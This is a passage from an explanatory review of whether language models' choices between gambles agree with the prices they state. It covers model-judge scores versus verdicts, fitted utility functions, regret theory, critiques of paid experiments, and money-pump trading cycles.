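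A more serious objection to assuming quasi-linear utility is that a limited budget can make sensible answers conflict. Suppose a user values a four-star room at $300 and a five-star room at $360, but has only $250 to spend. The most she can pay for either room is $250, so her separate prices imply that they are equally good. But if both rooms cost $100, she would pay up to $60 more for the five-star one. Her answers conflict by $60, though both are sensible. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out binding budgets. Several of their user statements stress low prices, so some of the conflicts may come from models reasonably answering as if the budget were tight.

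Unlike the previous study, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models make choices. It gave them 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel and told them to decide for a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, price and several other features. From the choices, the researchers estimated how strongly each feature and each dollar affected the decision. If a harbour view raised a room's appeal as much as a HK$300 price cut, the implied willingness to pay for the view would be HK$300.

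The larger models produced interpretable values, generally higher than those of human guests in an earlier study. The method didn't work for some smaller models, which kept picking whichever room came first or seemed to prefer higher prices. Reusens and colleagues never asked the models to state a price, so they couldn't compare the implied values with stated ones. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both hotel studies and would suit a combined test, much like the Warwick experiment but without gambles, in which an experimenter infers values from the model's choices between rooms and then asks it to state prices.

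### Two maps of one model's attitude to risk

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* turns the choices and prices of Google's Gemma-2-9B into two maps of its risk preferences. All the gambles have the same three prizes, so three probabilities that add up to one fully describe each gamble, and every possible gamble can be plotted as a point in a triangle.

They made one map from stated prices for gambles from all over the triangle. The paper calls these certainty equivalents, although they are buying prices. The other map came from a chain of 3,000 choices:

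1. The model chooses between two gambles.
2. The chosen gamble stays, and a random new gamble replaces the rejected one.
3. The model chooses again, without seeing its earlier choices.

The chain stays longer at gambles that the model tends to choose. Suppose each gamble has a fixed strength, s, and the model chooses according to this rule:

probability of choosing A over B = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

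In the long run, the chain then visits each gamble in proportion to its strength, so the density of visits maps the model's preferences.

The map from choices had finer, more gradual contours than the map from prices. This difference does not show a reversal. For example, if gamble A is twice as strong as gamble B in the choices, but the model prices them at $51 and $50, the maps will look quite different at those two points even though A is higher than B on both. The researchers also smoothed the choice map, which may explain some of its gradual contours.

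They found some evidence that the two maps capture the same thing. For each map, they identified the pattern of activity inside the model that went with a preference for a gamble. The two patterns had a correlation of −0.63 in the first layer but 0.64 in layer 41, close to the output. Adding either pattern to the model's activity made the model take more risks, and subtracting either made it more cautious. But a correlation between patterns doesn't measure how often a choice conflicts with a price.

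Apart from its prizes and its use of buying prices, the study differs from the 2026 test mainly in lacking a count of how often the model's choices and prices disagreed. The researchers collected prices for the same gambles that appeared in the choices, so anyone with the data could easily count how often the model chose the gamble with the lower price.

### The same choice in two response formats

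A model's apparent preferences can change even when both questions ask for a choice. In 2026, a researcher had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose repeatedly between two tasks from a list of twelve. The list included writing a poem, designing a water filter, several harmful tasks, "do nothing" and "do anything you like". In one format, the model answered in free text, and a second model identified its choice. In the other format, the model being tested had to return one of the two options in a fixed structure.

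The researcher converted the choices into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking options from pairwise comparisons:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(rating of B − rating of A))

"Do nothing" had a rating of zero. Every other task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but its size often differed a lot between formats, sometimes by more than sampling error would explain.

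Part of the difference came from refusals, since both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely. Free text also left more room to reason. But a change in noise alone can change the size of the ratings. A gap of 1 between two ratings means the model picks the higher-rated task 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. A format that only made answers less random would multiply all the ratings by the same factor, spreading them out without changing their order. Different factors for different tasks would point to some other effect of the format.

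The study also measured the value of doing two tasks in a row, both directly and by adding the tasks' separate ratings. The two values correlated, though far from perfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone may be happy to write one poem but not two.

Like the gambling test, this experiment keeps the options fixed and changes how the model answers. It involves no prices, and the matching signs mean that there was no reversal between doing a task and doing nothing. But it raises a concern about the gambling test, where the model names a bet when choosing and gives a number when pricing. Because the response format changes along with the question, some of the disagreement could come from the format.

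### Verdicts and scores from model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge other models' answers. The judge can pick the better of two answers, which resembles choosing between gambles, or score each answer separately, which resembles pricing them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. The separate scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, tied in 59.8% of pairs, while the direct comparisons tied in only 3.9%. The judge therefore gave two answers the same score but named one of them as better in at least 55.9% of pairs.

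How inconsistent the judge appears depends on how one counts ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a conflict whenever the scores tie but the verdict picks a winner, which would make GPT-5's conflict rate at least 56%. The gambling test splits a tie evenly between the two bets, so under its rule these pairs would add about 28 points to the disagreement rate. Counting only strict reversals would exclude all of these pairs.

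In 3,662 pairs, the two answers got the same score even though a reference rating favoured one. When the judge compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and agreed with the reference in 78.5%. In Landesberg's main data, the judge used only about 20 different scores, too few to record small differences. Prices for gambles could also miss small differences if a model rounds them to convenient numbers.

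Finer scores reduce these conflicts but don't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues replaced each single score with an average of the scores on a finer scale, weighted by how likely the judge was to give each one. Their full method, which also changes how the judge handles comparisons, cut Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate from 23.3% to 14.9%.

Scores and verdicts conflict much more often when the options are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared the two for thirteen judges. On an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, the most consistent judge's scores and verdicts agreed 78% of the time. On a hard set, where one model had written all the answers, no judge's agreed more than 42% of the time. That is less than the 50% expected from two unrelated yes-or-no answers, so ties probably count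 as conflicts here too. The gambling test similarly produced few conflicts on the dominance checks and many on bets of similar value.

The gambling test relies on repeated answers, which are less common in this research. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of good answers, collecting 50 verdicts per pair and 50 scores per answer. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but on average only 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its majority verdict. Yagubyan concludes that forced comparisons can produce a winner even when the preference is weak or nonexistent.

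However, a small gap in scores is not a reversal. Suppose one answer always scores 9, while the other scores 9 in 80% of calls and 8 in the rest. The average gap is 0.2 points, and the equivalent of the price share is 0.6 in favour of the first answer. If the judge picks that answer 95% of the time, the disagreement rate is 41%, even though the verdicts and scores favour the same answer. The 50 scores per answer would be enough to calculate this share for every pair, but the paper reports only average gaps.

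Model judges provide far more data than gambles do, but a score is less meaningful than a price because it isn't a sum the judge would accept in exchange for the answer. Many of the questions also have a better and a worse answer, so a conflict between the judge's score and its choice may be a mistake about quality. Choosing either bet isn't a mistake in that sense when a P-bet and a dollar bet have similar expected value.

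Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one comparison to the next. When a judge first wrote down criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair of answers, its verdicts changed about 16% less often when the two answers swapped places. An experimenter could try the same idea with gambles by having a model write down how it will weigh probabilities against prizes, then including that text in both the choice and the pricing prompts. If reversals became much rarer, a shift in those weights between the two questions would be a likely cause.

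## What a reversal implies about a single utility function

If one utility function lay behind all of a model's answers, its choices and prices would rank every pair of bets the same way. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. One utility function covers both bets and every sum of money.
2. When the model chooses, it picks the bet with the higher utility.
3. When the model prices a bet, it states the sum that has the same utility as the bet.
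4. More money has more utility.

A reliable reversal contradicts the conclusion, so at least one premise is false, but the reversal doesn't show which.

None of the premises involves expected utility. Someone could square every probability, or treat any chance below 10% as zero, and still never show a reversal, as long as she used the same rule for choosing and pricing. A reversal is therefore evidence against a much weaker claim than expected utility theory, and replacing that theory with a more realistic rule for weighing risks is not enough to explain the reversal.

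When answers vary from call to call, the argument also needs a premise about noise, such as the one behind the same-side condition. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that a failed test may be evidence against the assumptions about noise rather than against stable preferences. But if a model chose the P-bet in 95% of calls and priced the dollar bet higher in 95%, explaining this with stable preferences would require noise to reverse nearly every answer in one of the tasks.

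### Preferences constructed by the question

Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, rejects the first premise. In his view, people often have no ranking in mind until someone asks for one. They then work out an answer using a method that suits the question, such as starting from the prize when asked to price a gamble. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe this view as the typical interpretation in research on preference reversals.

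A constructed preference can still be steady, because someone who always prices bets by the same method will give similar prices each time. Consistent answers within one task are therefore not evidence against Slovic's view. A model's ranking would be stronger evidence for his view if it depended on details that give no reason to prefer either bet. For example, the model might change its choice when the experimenter rewords the question, or change its prices when asked for a certainty equivalent instead of a selling price. Other tasks, such as rating each bet from 0 to 100, might produce rankings that agree with neither the choices nor the prices.

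Almost any set of answers fits this explanation, which is its weakness. It makes firm predictions only when combined with a specific account of how people or models construct their answers, such as scale compatibility.

### One utility function with a biased answer

The model may instead have one ranking but state prices that don't reflect it accurately, in which case only the third premise is false. Economists who compare choices with price lists tend to interpret conflicts between them as measurement errors of this kind. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, one group argued for treating choices as the "gold standard". The Warwick experiment supports this for gambles, since most reversals disappeared when the researchers inferred values from choices.

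But the bias could also be in the choices. Suppose a model prices every bet at its expected value but chooses cautiously. It prices an 80% chance of $10 (the P-bet) at $8 and a 25% chance of $40 (the dollar bet) at $10, then chooses the P-bet. It also takes a sure $9 over either bet. The sure-sum diagnostic would classify this as overpricing of the dollar bet, because it uses choices as the standard. But if the model's goal is to win as much as possible on average, its prices are correct and the error is in how it chooses.

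An experimenter can settle this for a model by supplying the utility function herself. The simplest way is to tell the model in every call to maximise its expected winnings and see which answers depart from that goal. A more demanding way is to train the preference into the model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, training it to choose between investments according to this function:

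value = r − β(r² + s²)

Here r is the expected return in percent, s is the standard deviation of the return, and a larger β means more caution. They trained one version with a β of 0.0045 and another with 0.0001. On new pairs of investments, the versions' choices implied β values of 0.00456 and 0.000087, close to the targets.

The function predicts the prices each version should give, though Buchanan and Foster did not ask for any. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%. The cautious version should choose the first, and should judge it as good as a sure return of about 7.5%, and the second as good as a sure return of about 4.2%. The bold version should choose the second, and its equivalent sure returns should be about 8.0% for the first and 11.8% for the second.

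If the stated figures changed with the training in this way, one utility function would plausibly govern both tasks. If they didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the training used only one-letter answers and might have taught the model only how to answer that kind of question.

### A separate ranking for each format

A model could also have two stable rankings, one for choosing and one for pricing. To test this, an experimenter could collect choices between many bets and prices for the same bets, then fit a separate ranking to each set of answers. If the model has two stable rankings, each should predict new answers in its own format well. The choice ranking should also mispredict price comparisons systematically, mainly when a P-bet is compared with a dollar bet.

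A model with one ranking and a steady bias in its prices would produce much the same results, because the bias would create a second ranking. More reasoning might separate the two explanations. If the model keeps its choices and changes its prices to match them, the prices were probably the error. If both rankings remain after careful reasoning, it is harder to call either one a mistake. In the 2026 test, the average gap between the choice share and the price share shrank by about a third at the highest reasoning setting. The separate averages for c and v would show whether the choices, the prices, or both changed.

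Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, faced a similar problem with social dilemmas, games in which a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. Their method jointly estimates a utility function and the ways a player might fail to maximize it, such as planning only one move ahead, repeating the last action or sometimes acting at random. Preferences estimated from 15 standard elicitation tasks did not consistently predict how models played. When fitted to one game, however, their method had some success in predicting play in the others.

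The same method could compare two accounts of the answers about gambles, one with a single utility function and a separate error rule for each task, and another with two utility functions. The account that more accurately predicted answers about new gambles would be better supported. But a flexible enough rule for pricing errors could explain any difference between choices and prices, so the experimenter would have to restrict the rule before seeing the data.

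### Preferences that go in a circle

The remaining possibility is that the prices are accurate but no single ranking exists. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden derived reversals this way from regret theory in *A Rationale for Preference Reversal* (1983). In this theory, a person choosing between two options expects to regret getting less than the other would have given her and to enjoy getting more, and large differences count disproportionately. A bet's appeal therefore depends on the alternative, so no fixed number can represent it.

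Suppose the P-bet is an 80% chance of $10 and the dollar bet is a 25% chance of $24, decided by separate draws. Someone compares them by how many dollars more each bet could pay than the other. She raises each of these differences to the power of 1.5, weights it by its probability, and picks the bet with the larger total. The P-bet pays $10 more with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so its total is 0.6 × 10^1.5, or about 19.0. The dollar bet pays $14 more with a probability of 0.2 and $24 more with a probability of 0.05, so its total is about 16.4, and she picks the P-bet.

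| Comparison | Total for the first option | Total for the second option | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet or dollar bet | 19.0 | 16.4 | P-bet |
| Dollar bet or a sure $7.50 | 16.8 | 15.4 | dollar bet |
| A sure $7.50 or P-bet | 4.1 | 3.2 | $7.50 |

Her choices are circular. She is indifferent between the P-bet and $7.16, and between the dollar bet and $7.79, so she makes a standard reversal even though she prices both bets honestly.

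Regret theory also makes a prediction that no utility function for single bets can match. Suppose one ticket, numbered from 1 to 100, decides both bets. The P-bet wins on tickets 1 to 80. In one version, the dollar bet wins on tickets 1 to 25, so it wins only when the P-bet does. In the other, it wins on tickets 76 to 100, so the P-bet loses on most of the tickets where the dollar bet wins.

Each bet has the same prize and the same chance of winning in both versions. But under the rule above, she chooses the P-bet in the first version (17.4 to 13.1) and the dollar bet in the second (26.1 to 23.7). Her prices stay the same because a pricing question involves only one bet.

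An experimenter could easily give a language model both versions. If the choice share fell sharply in the second version while the prices stayed the same, regret would be a serious candidate for explaining the reversal. She should also renumber the tickets without changing how often the bets win together, to check that the model isn't just reacting to the ticket numbers.

In people, few reversals with gambles came from circular choices, according to the sure-sum diagnostic, so regret is unlikely to be the main cause. Language models could be different.

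### The critique of paid experiments

In three papers, four economists argued that reversals in paid experiments might not reveal circular preferences, because the price a person states for a bet might not be its true value to them. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure gives people a reason to state their true price only if they satisfy the independence axiom. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (1987), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that someone who violates the axiom can reverse even with a single, non-circular ranking of all gambles.

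Suppose, for example, that a person squares the chance of winning more than each possible sum before she works out what a gamble is worth. An 80% chance of $10 is then worth 0.64 × $10, or $6.40, to her, and a 25% chance of $60 is worth 0.0625 × $60, or $3.75. She therefore chooses the first gamble, which is the P-bet.

Now she must state a selling price for each bet, and a random device will make a counteroffer between $0 and $60, with every sum equally likely. Each price she could state creates a different overall gamble, combining the chance of selling at various sums with the chance of keeping and playing the bet. If she applies her squaring rule to the whole gamble, her best prices are $7.97 for the P-bet and $8.88 for the dollar bet.

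She has reversed, although neither bet is worth that much to her on its own. Squaring shrinks a 25% chance of $60 severely when that is all she has, but much less when the counteroffers already give her a good chance of a large sum.

Charles Holt (1986), in *Preference Reversals and the Independence Axiom*, made a related argument about Grether and Plott's method of paying for one decision drawn at random. This payment rule turns the whole session into one large gamble. If a person violates independence, her best set of answers for the session may differ from the answers she would give to each question alone.

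Uzi Segal (1988), in *Does the Preference Reversal Phenomenon Necessarily Contradict the Independence Axiom?*, showed that preference reversals need not violate the independence axiom. The pricing procedure has two stages, a random counteroffer and then possibly the gamble itself. People who do not treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same final chances can state prices that differ from what the gamble is worth to them, even if they satisfy independence.

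This critique doesn't apply to a model that answers a hypothetical question about its selling price. No counteroffer follows, no random draw selects an answer for payment, and separate calls don't form a session, so payment procedures can't cause the model's reversals. It also doesn't apply to the first student experiment of 1971, where nobody played the bets. Reversals were still common in that experiment, so payment procedures can't be their only cause in people.

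Hypothetical questions, though, offer no reward for an accurate answer. An experimenter might try to fix this by describing the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure in the prompt, but the critique could then apply again if the model worked out which price was best for it under the procedure.

### Coherent choices without prices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that language models' choices fit a utility function well. They wrote up 500 possible outcomes as short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order of the options and telling the models to answer only "A" or "B". For each pair, they combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

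They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

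Larger models' preferences were more decisive and fitted this formula better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from deciding every pair by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Andrews calls the strength of this finding contested, citing 2026 tests by Ajayi and colleagues that found substantial incoherence.

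A rate below 1% also doesn't rule out regret in choices between gambles. Regret theory predicts cycles in particular triples, such as a P-bet, a dollar bet and a sure sum between their prices, and a random sample of outcomes may contain few such triples.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices closer to gambles, between investments described by expected return and standard deviation. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every model preferred an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk. On a transitivity score, where 1 means no circular preferences, eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857.

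The models did much worse at ignoring the labels on their options. A model choosing between two identical investments should pick each label half the time, but nine of the twelve models favoured one label at least 95% of the time on average. Before scoring transitivity, the researchers corrected for this bias by asking each question in both orders.

In another test, they added a third investment that was worse than both of the others. This shouldn't affect the odds between the original two, but it did in every model. If the odds changed by a factor of F, the score was:

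score = 2 ÷ (1 + F)

Unchanged odds score 1, and odds that triple score 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

A model can fail this test and still have a stable ranking, because the odds can change a lot without changing which option it favours. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is relatively stable but their strength is not, and that this matters only when two options are almost equally good. Many pairs in a reversal test are close to equal by design. A choice question also shows two bets and a pricing question shows one, so sensitivity to the rest of the prompt could contribute to reversals.

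The models answered without reasoning, so these scores may not apply to models that reason first. The prompts also left out how the two investments' returns were related, so the experiment couldn't test whether regret affected the choices.

### Utilities that don't act as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities predict anything besides choices. They had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and adopting government policies. They fitted a utility function for each model and area, then used it to predict choices left out of the fit.

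Mean accuracy was 94.4%, and it was at least 88.9% for every model and area. Some predictions must have been easy, since saving 1,000 people is better than saving one. But accuracy was 92.1% for policies, which didn't involve numbers of people saved.

The researchers then offered the outcomes as rewards. Each model completed the same writing task under two prompts, which differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the work won a competition. One reward came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two texts without knowing which reward went with which.

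| What differed between the two prompts | Side expected to win | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model ranked high or low | high-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort, or none | strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | world-class | 61.2% |

A preferred reward made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could have done better, since they did when told to try hard. Neither a larger gap between the two rewards' utilities nor letting the models reason before writing an essay helped.

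This is not a violation of procedure invariance, because writing a better essay isn't another way of stating a preference. A professional translator might care much more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. But they didn't ignore consequences altogether. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat what they produced with no reward at stake only 40.5% of the time.

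Zhou and Ackerman's study shows that a utility function can predict a model's choices accurately without influencing how hard the model works. They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences affect behaviour in other settings. Pricing a bet resembles choosing much more than writing an essay does, so the result doesn't show that prices will also depart from fitted utilities. But it is a reason to test whether fitted utilities predict prices instead of assuming they do.

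### Why a good fit to choices is not enough

All three studies fitted their utility functions to choices alone, so even a perfect fit could not test procedure invariance. The person in the earlier example gives probability more weight when she chooses than when she prices. Her choices are never circular, and a function fitted to them would predict every new choice correctly. Her prices also form a consistent ranking. Yet she reverses her preference between the opening pair of bets every time.

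This is possible because a utility function fitted to choices only summarises them. If the choices rank every option in a finite set without cycles, such a function can represent them. Andrews similarly points out that if a model passes an exact test of rationality, no further test of the same data can show it to be irrational. But both results apply only to the answers the experimenter collected, so they don't guarantee that a function fitted to choices will also fit the model's prices.

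A model can therefore choose coherently between gambles and still show frequent reversals. The four models in the 2026 reversal test might well have scored highly on all the choice tests above. When Ford and colleagues fitted one function to two kinds of question about value, five of their six models failed in every group.

With a small change, the method of Mazeika and colleagues could test procedure invariance. The experimenter could include gambles and sure sums of money among the outcomes, fit a utility function to the model's choices, and find the sum with the same average utility as each gamble. The experimenter could then ask the model to price the gambles in separate calls. If the function gave the dollar bet the same average utility as $7 but the model priced it at $12, the function would fail to predict the price, even if it predicted every choice.

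### Are choosing and pricing one task?

A defender of the single utility function could reply that a model has to be consistent only within one role or task, which is in line with Andrews's advice to fix a model's role. On this view, the pricing question puts the model in the role of a seller and the choice question puts it in the role of a gambler, so a conflict between its answers would be no stranger than a disagreement between two people. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that giving models expert roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist, made their choices from budgets substantially less consistent.

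Asking for a selling price may prompt bargaining habits that have nothing to do with how good the bet is. Choosing and pricing also require answers in different formats. And if regret matters, choosing between two bets involves a comparison that pricing one bet does not. A person who cares about regret could understand both questions perfectly and still rank the bets differently in each.

Choosing and pricing can be treated as one task because a selling price is the amount at which the owner would switch from keeping the bet to taking the money. A model that prices a bet at $12 but takes $9 instead of the bet has therefore given contradictory answers about the same two options. Describing the model as a seller in one call and a gambler in the other doesn't remove the contradiction, unless the two roles are supposed to have different preferences.

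Andrews's treatment of wording supports the same conclusion. He expects that the same formal problem may get different answers when it is worded differently, and he counts the resulting violations as real. He doesn't discuss choosing and pricing, which differ in more than wording. But a role is normally defined by who is deciding and what they want, and neither has to change when someone asks for a price instead of a choice.

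If every new kind of question created a new role, no two answers could be inconsistent. A utility function that changed with the question would fit any set of reversals, but it could not predict prices from choices.

It therefore seems reasonable to treat choosing and pricing as one task when the prompts make them equivalent, and to be more cautious when a prompt only asks what the model would sell a bet for. To make them equivalent, an experimenter could describe the same gambler in every call, with the same wealth and goal, and replace the selling price with the sum that gambler would value exactly as much as the bet. If the reversals persisted, a difference in roles would no longer be a good explanation. If they mostly disappeared, the original prices probably reflected how sellers behave more than the value the model assigned to the bets.

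## Whether a reversal can be turned into a loss

An agent that reverses its preferences can lose money without ever playing a bet, if a trader deals with it at its own prices. Suppose an agent prefers the P-bet to the dollar bet, would pay $5 for the dollar bet, and would sell the P-bet for $3.50. A trader who owns both bets can do the following:

1. The trader sells the agent the dollar bet for $5.
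2. The trader offers the P-bet in exchange for the dollar bet, and the agent accepts because it prefers the P-bet.
3. The trader buys the P-bet back for $3.50.

The agent has lost $1.50 and holds neither bet, while the trader has both bets again and can start over. Economists call this cycle a money pump. An agent that began with $100 and never changed its answers could go through 64 rounds. It would then have $4, too little to buy the dollar bet again.

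### The exact condition

The trader can charge as much as the agent would pay for the dollar bet, and can pay as little as the agent would accept for the P-bet. If the swap is free, the cycle makes a certain profit only when

willingness to pay for the dollar bet > selling price of the P-bet

The agent must also still prefer the P-bet when the trader offers the swap, and must not change its selling price after spending the $5. For an opposite reversal, the two bets switch roles, so the agent must be willing to pay more for the P-bet than it would accept for the dollar bet.

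A reversal in selling prices doesn't establish this condition, because someone who asks $6 for a bet may be unwilling to pay nearly that much for it. Buying prices alone don't establish it either. Both agents below choose the P-bet but price the dollar bet higher, whether they are buying or selling.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the dollar bet | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Would accept for the dollar bet | $6.00 | $6.00 |
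| Would pay for the P-bet | $3.20 | $2.80 |
| Would accept for the P-bet | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Trader's result per round | gains $1.50 | loses $0.50 |

The second agent's answers conflict just as clearly, but nobody can use this cycle to profit from them because of the gap between the agent's buying and selling prices.

People often have such a gap. In the 1971 experiments of Lichtenstein and Slovic, sellers greatly overpriced the dollar bets, but buyers offered 4 cents less than expected value for them. Sellers asked 7 cents less than expected value for the P-bets. A trader who sold a dollar bet and bought a P-bet of equal expected value at these prices would therefore make only 3 cents on average. However, the buyers and sellers were different students and priced different sets of bets.

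Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, collected buying and selling prices from the same 175 students. The dollar bet was a 19% chance of £18, worth £3.42 on average, and the P-bet was an 81% chance of £4, worth £3.24. The average buying price for the dollar bet was above £3.42 and the average selling price for the P-bet was below £3.24, so on average the students met the price condition by more than 18p. But a trader could profit only from students who also chose the P-bet, and the averages don't show how many of those students met the condition.

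The experimenter in the 2026 test asked the models only for selling prices, so we can't tell from the reversal rates how often the cycle would work on them. An experimenter could find out by also asking, for each pair, the most the model would pay for the dollar bet.

### Experiments that ran the cycle

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran the cycle on people with real money. According to a review by Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then repeated the set. The researchers told one group that they could trade with a participant in any way that matched her stated decisions, but did not mention the cycle. After the first set, they ran the cycle once for every pair in which she had reversed. Someone who chose the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the dollar bet at $5 lost $2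 of her $7 stake.

| | Reversals per person, first set | Second set | Average price difference in a reversal, first set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trading cycle | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Trading cycle | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

At these prices, one round of trading per reversal would have cost the average participant about $7.90 after the first set and $2.80 after the second. The number of reversals fell by about a third in the group that went through the trading cycle and by about a tenth in the other group. The trading group's larger drop came mostly from starting with more reversals, since both groups finished with almost the same number. The groups differed more clearly in the size of their reversals, which were already smaller in the trading group before anyone had lost money and then shrank by nearly half.

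Participants had agreed in advance to trade at their stated prices, so their losses don't prove that they would have entered the cycle willingly. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure those were selling prices, so the researchers could make someone buy a bet for more than she would have chosen to pay. They also tried a second pricing procedure that avoided this problem and got much the same results.

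Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested the cycle on its own. Their 83 participants saw one pair of bets at a time, stated which they preferred, and gave a "fair" price for each. Participants who reversed went through one round of the cycle for real money and then answered again. They repeated this until their prices matched their choice, and only then saw the next pair.

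Twenty-nine people reversed on the first pair, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Sixteen people reversed on the second pair and seven on the third. By the third pair, 40 people had been through the cycle at least once. One of them reversed on that pair, compared with six of the 43 who had not.

This is good evidence that people quickly learn to avoid the trap, but we can learn little from it about whether they discover what the bets are worth to them. Nobody played a bet in this experiment, so the participants' feelings about the bets didn't affect their winnings. A person could protect herself by giving any consistent answers, including ones that misrepresented her preferences.

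Loomes and colleagues add that inconsistent choices rarely lead to such quick and visible losses in ordinary life, except in confidence tricks. They suspect that people avoid these tricks mainly through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

### Experience without a money pump

In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) tested whether an ordinary market would have the same effect. In one version, groups of five people each owned a bet and submitted sealed asking prices. The person with the lowest price sold her bet for the second-lowest price, and the other four played theirs. In another, an auctioneer lowered the price until only one seller remained. A third group priced the bets individually under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Everyone priced each bet five times in a row, saw the results, and then chose between the two bets.

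The next table gives the results for participants whose pay depended on their decisions. It shows standard reversals as a share of P-bet choices and opposite reversals as a share of dollar-bet choices.

| Pricing method | Standard, first price | Standard, fifth price | Opposite, first price | Opposite, fifth price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-price auction | 75.0% | 27.8% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Falling-price auction | 62.1% | 31.0% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
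| Individual pricing | 72.7% | 40.0% | 11.1% | 0% |

In the sealed-price auction, the usual excess of standard reversals disappeared, but some choices and prices still conflicted. Out of 60 choices, standard reversals fell from 27 to 10, while opposite reversals rose from 2 to 8. The figures for the falling-price auction are less reliable because only 11 of its 40 choices favoured the dollar bet.

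The auction may also have changed people's prices without improving them. Cox and Grether's participants tended to move their asking prices towards earlier market prices. The market price was the second-lowest of five asking prices, which is usually low. Asking prices vary more for the dollar bet than for the P-bet, so following the market lowers dollar-bet prices more and removes some standard reversals.

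To avoid this bias, Loomes and colleagues set the market price at the middle of the group's prices. They repeated each auction six times, and one decision, drawn at random at the end, determined what each student received.

| Prices compared with choices | Standard reversals, first round | Standard, sixth round | Opposite, first round | Opposite, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 of 175 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
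| Buying prices | 39 of 175 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

Reversals hardly declined, but the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, which could make people easier for a trader to exploit. If the gap closed completely, everyone who made a standard reversal would meet the condition for the cycle.

Playing the bets may matter more than trading them. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, compared people who only imagined the gambles with people who saw them played but earned nothing from the results. The total reversal rate was about the same, at 41% and 39%. But the gap between how often people chose the P-bet and how often they priced it higher was 28 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second. When the gambles were played, the researchers could no longer reject the hypothesis that people had stable preferences and made random errors.

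### Could a trader exploit a language model?

A model that receives each offer in a separate call has no record of its losses, so it can't learn from them. Each trade looks acceptable on its own, and the hundredth round looks the same as the first. The people in Chu and Chu's experiment stopped after one or two rounds because they remembered their losses.

An agent that keeps a record of its trades might refuse to repeat the cycle, but it would need to notice the pattern early to avoid any loss. If it buys the dollar bet for $5, swaps it for the P-bet, and only then refuses to trade, it has still paid $5 for a bet that it would sell for $3.50.

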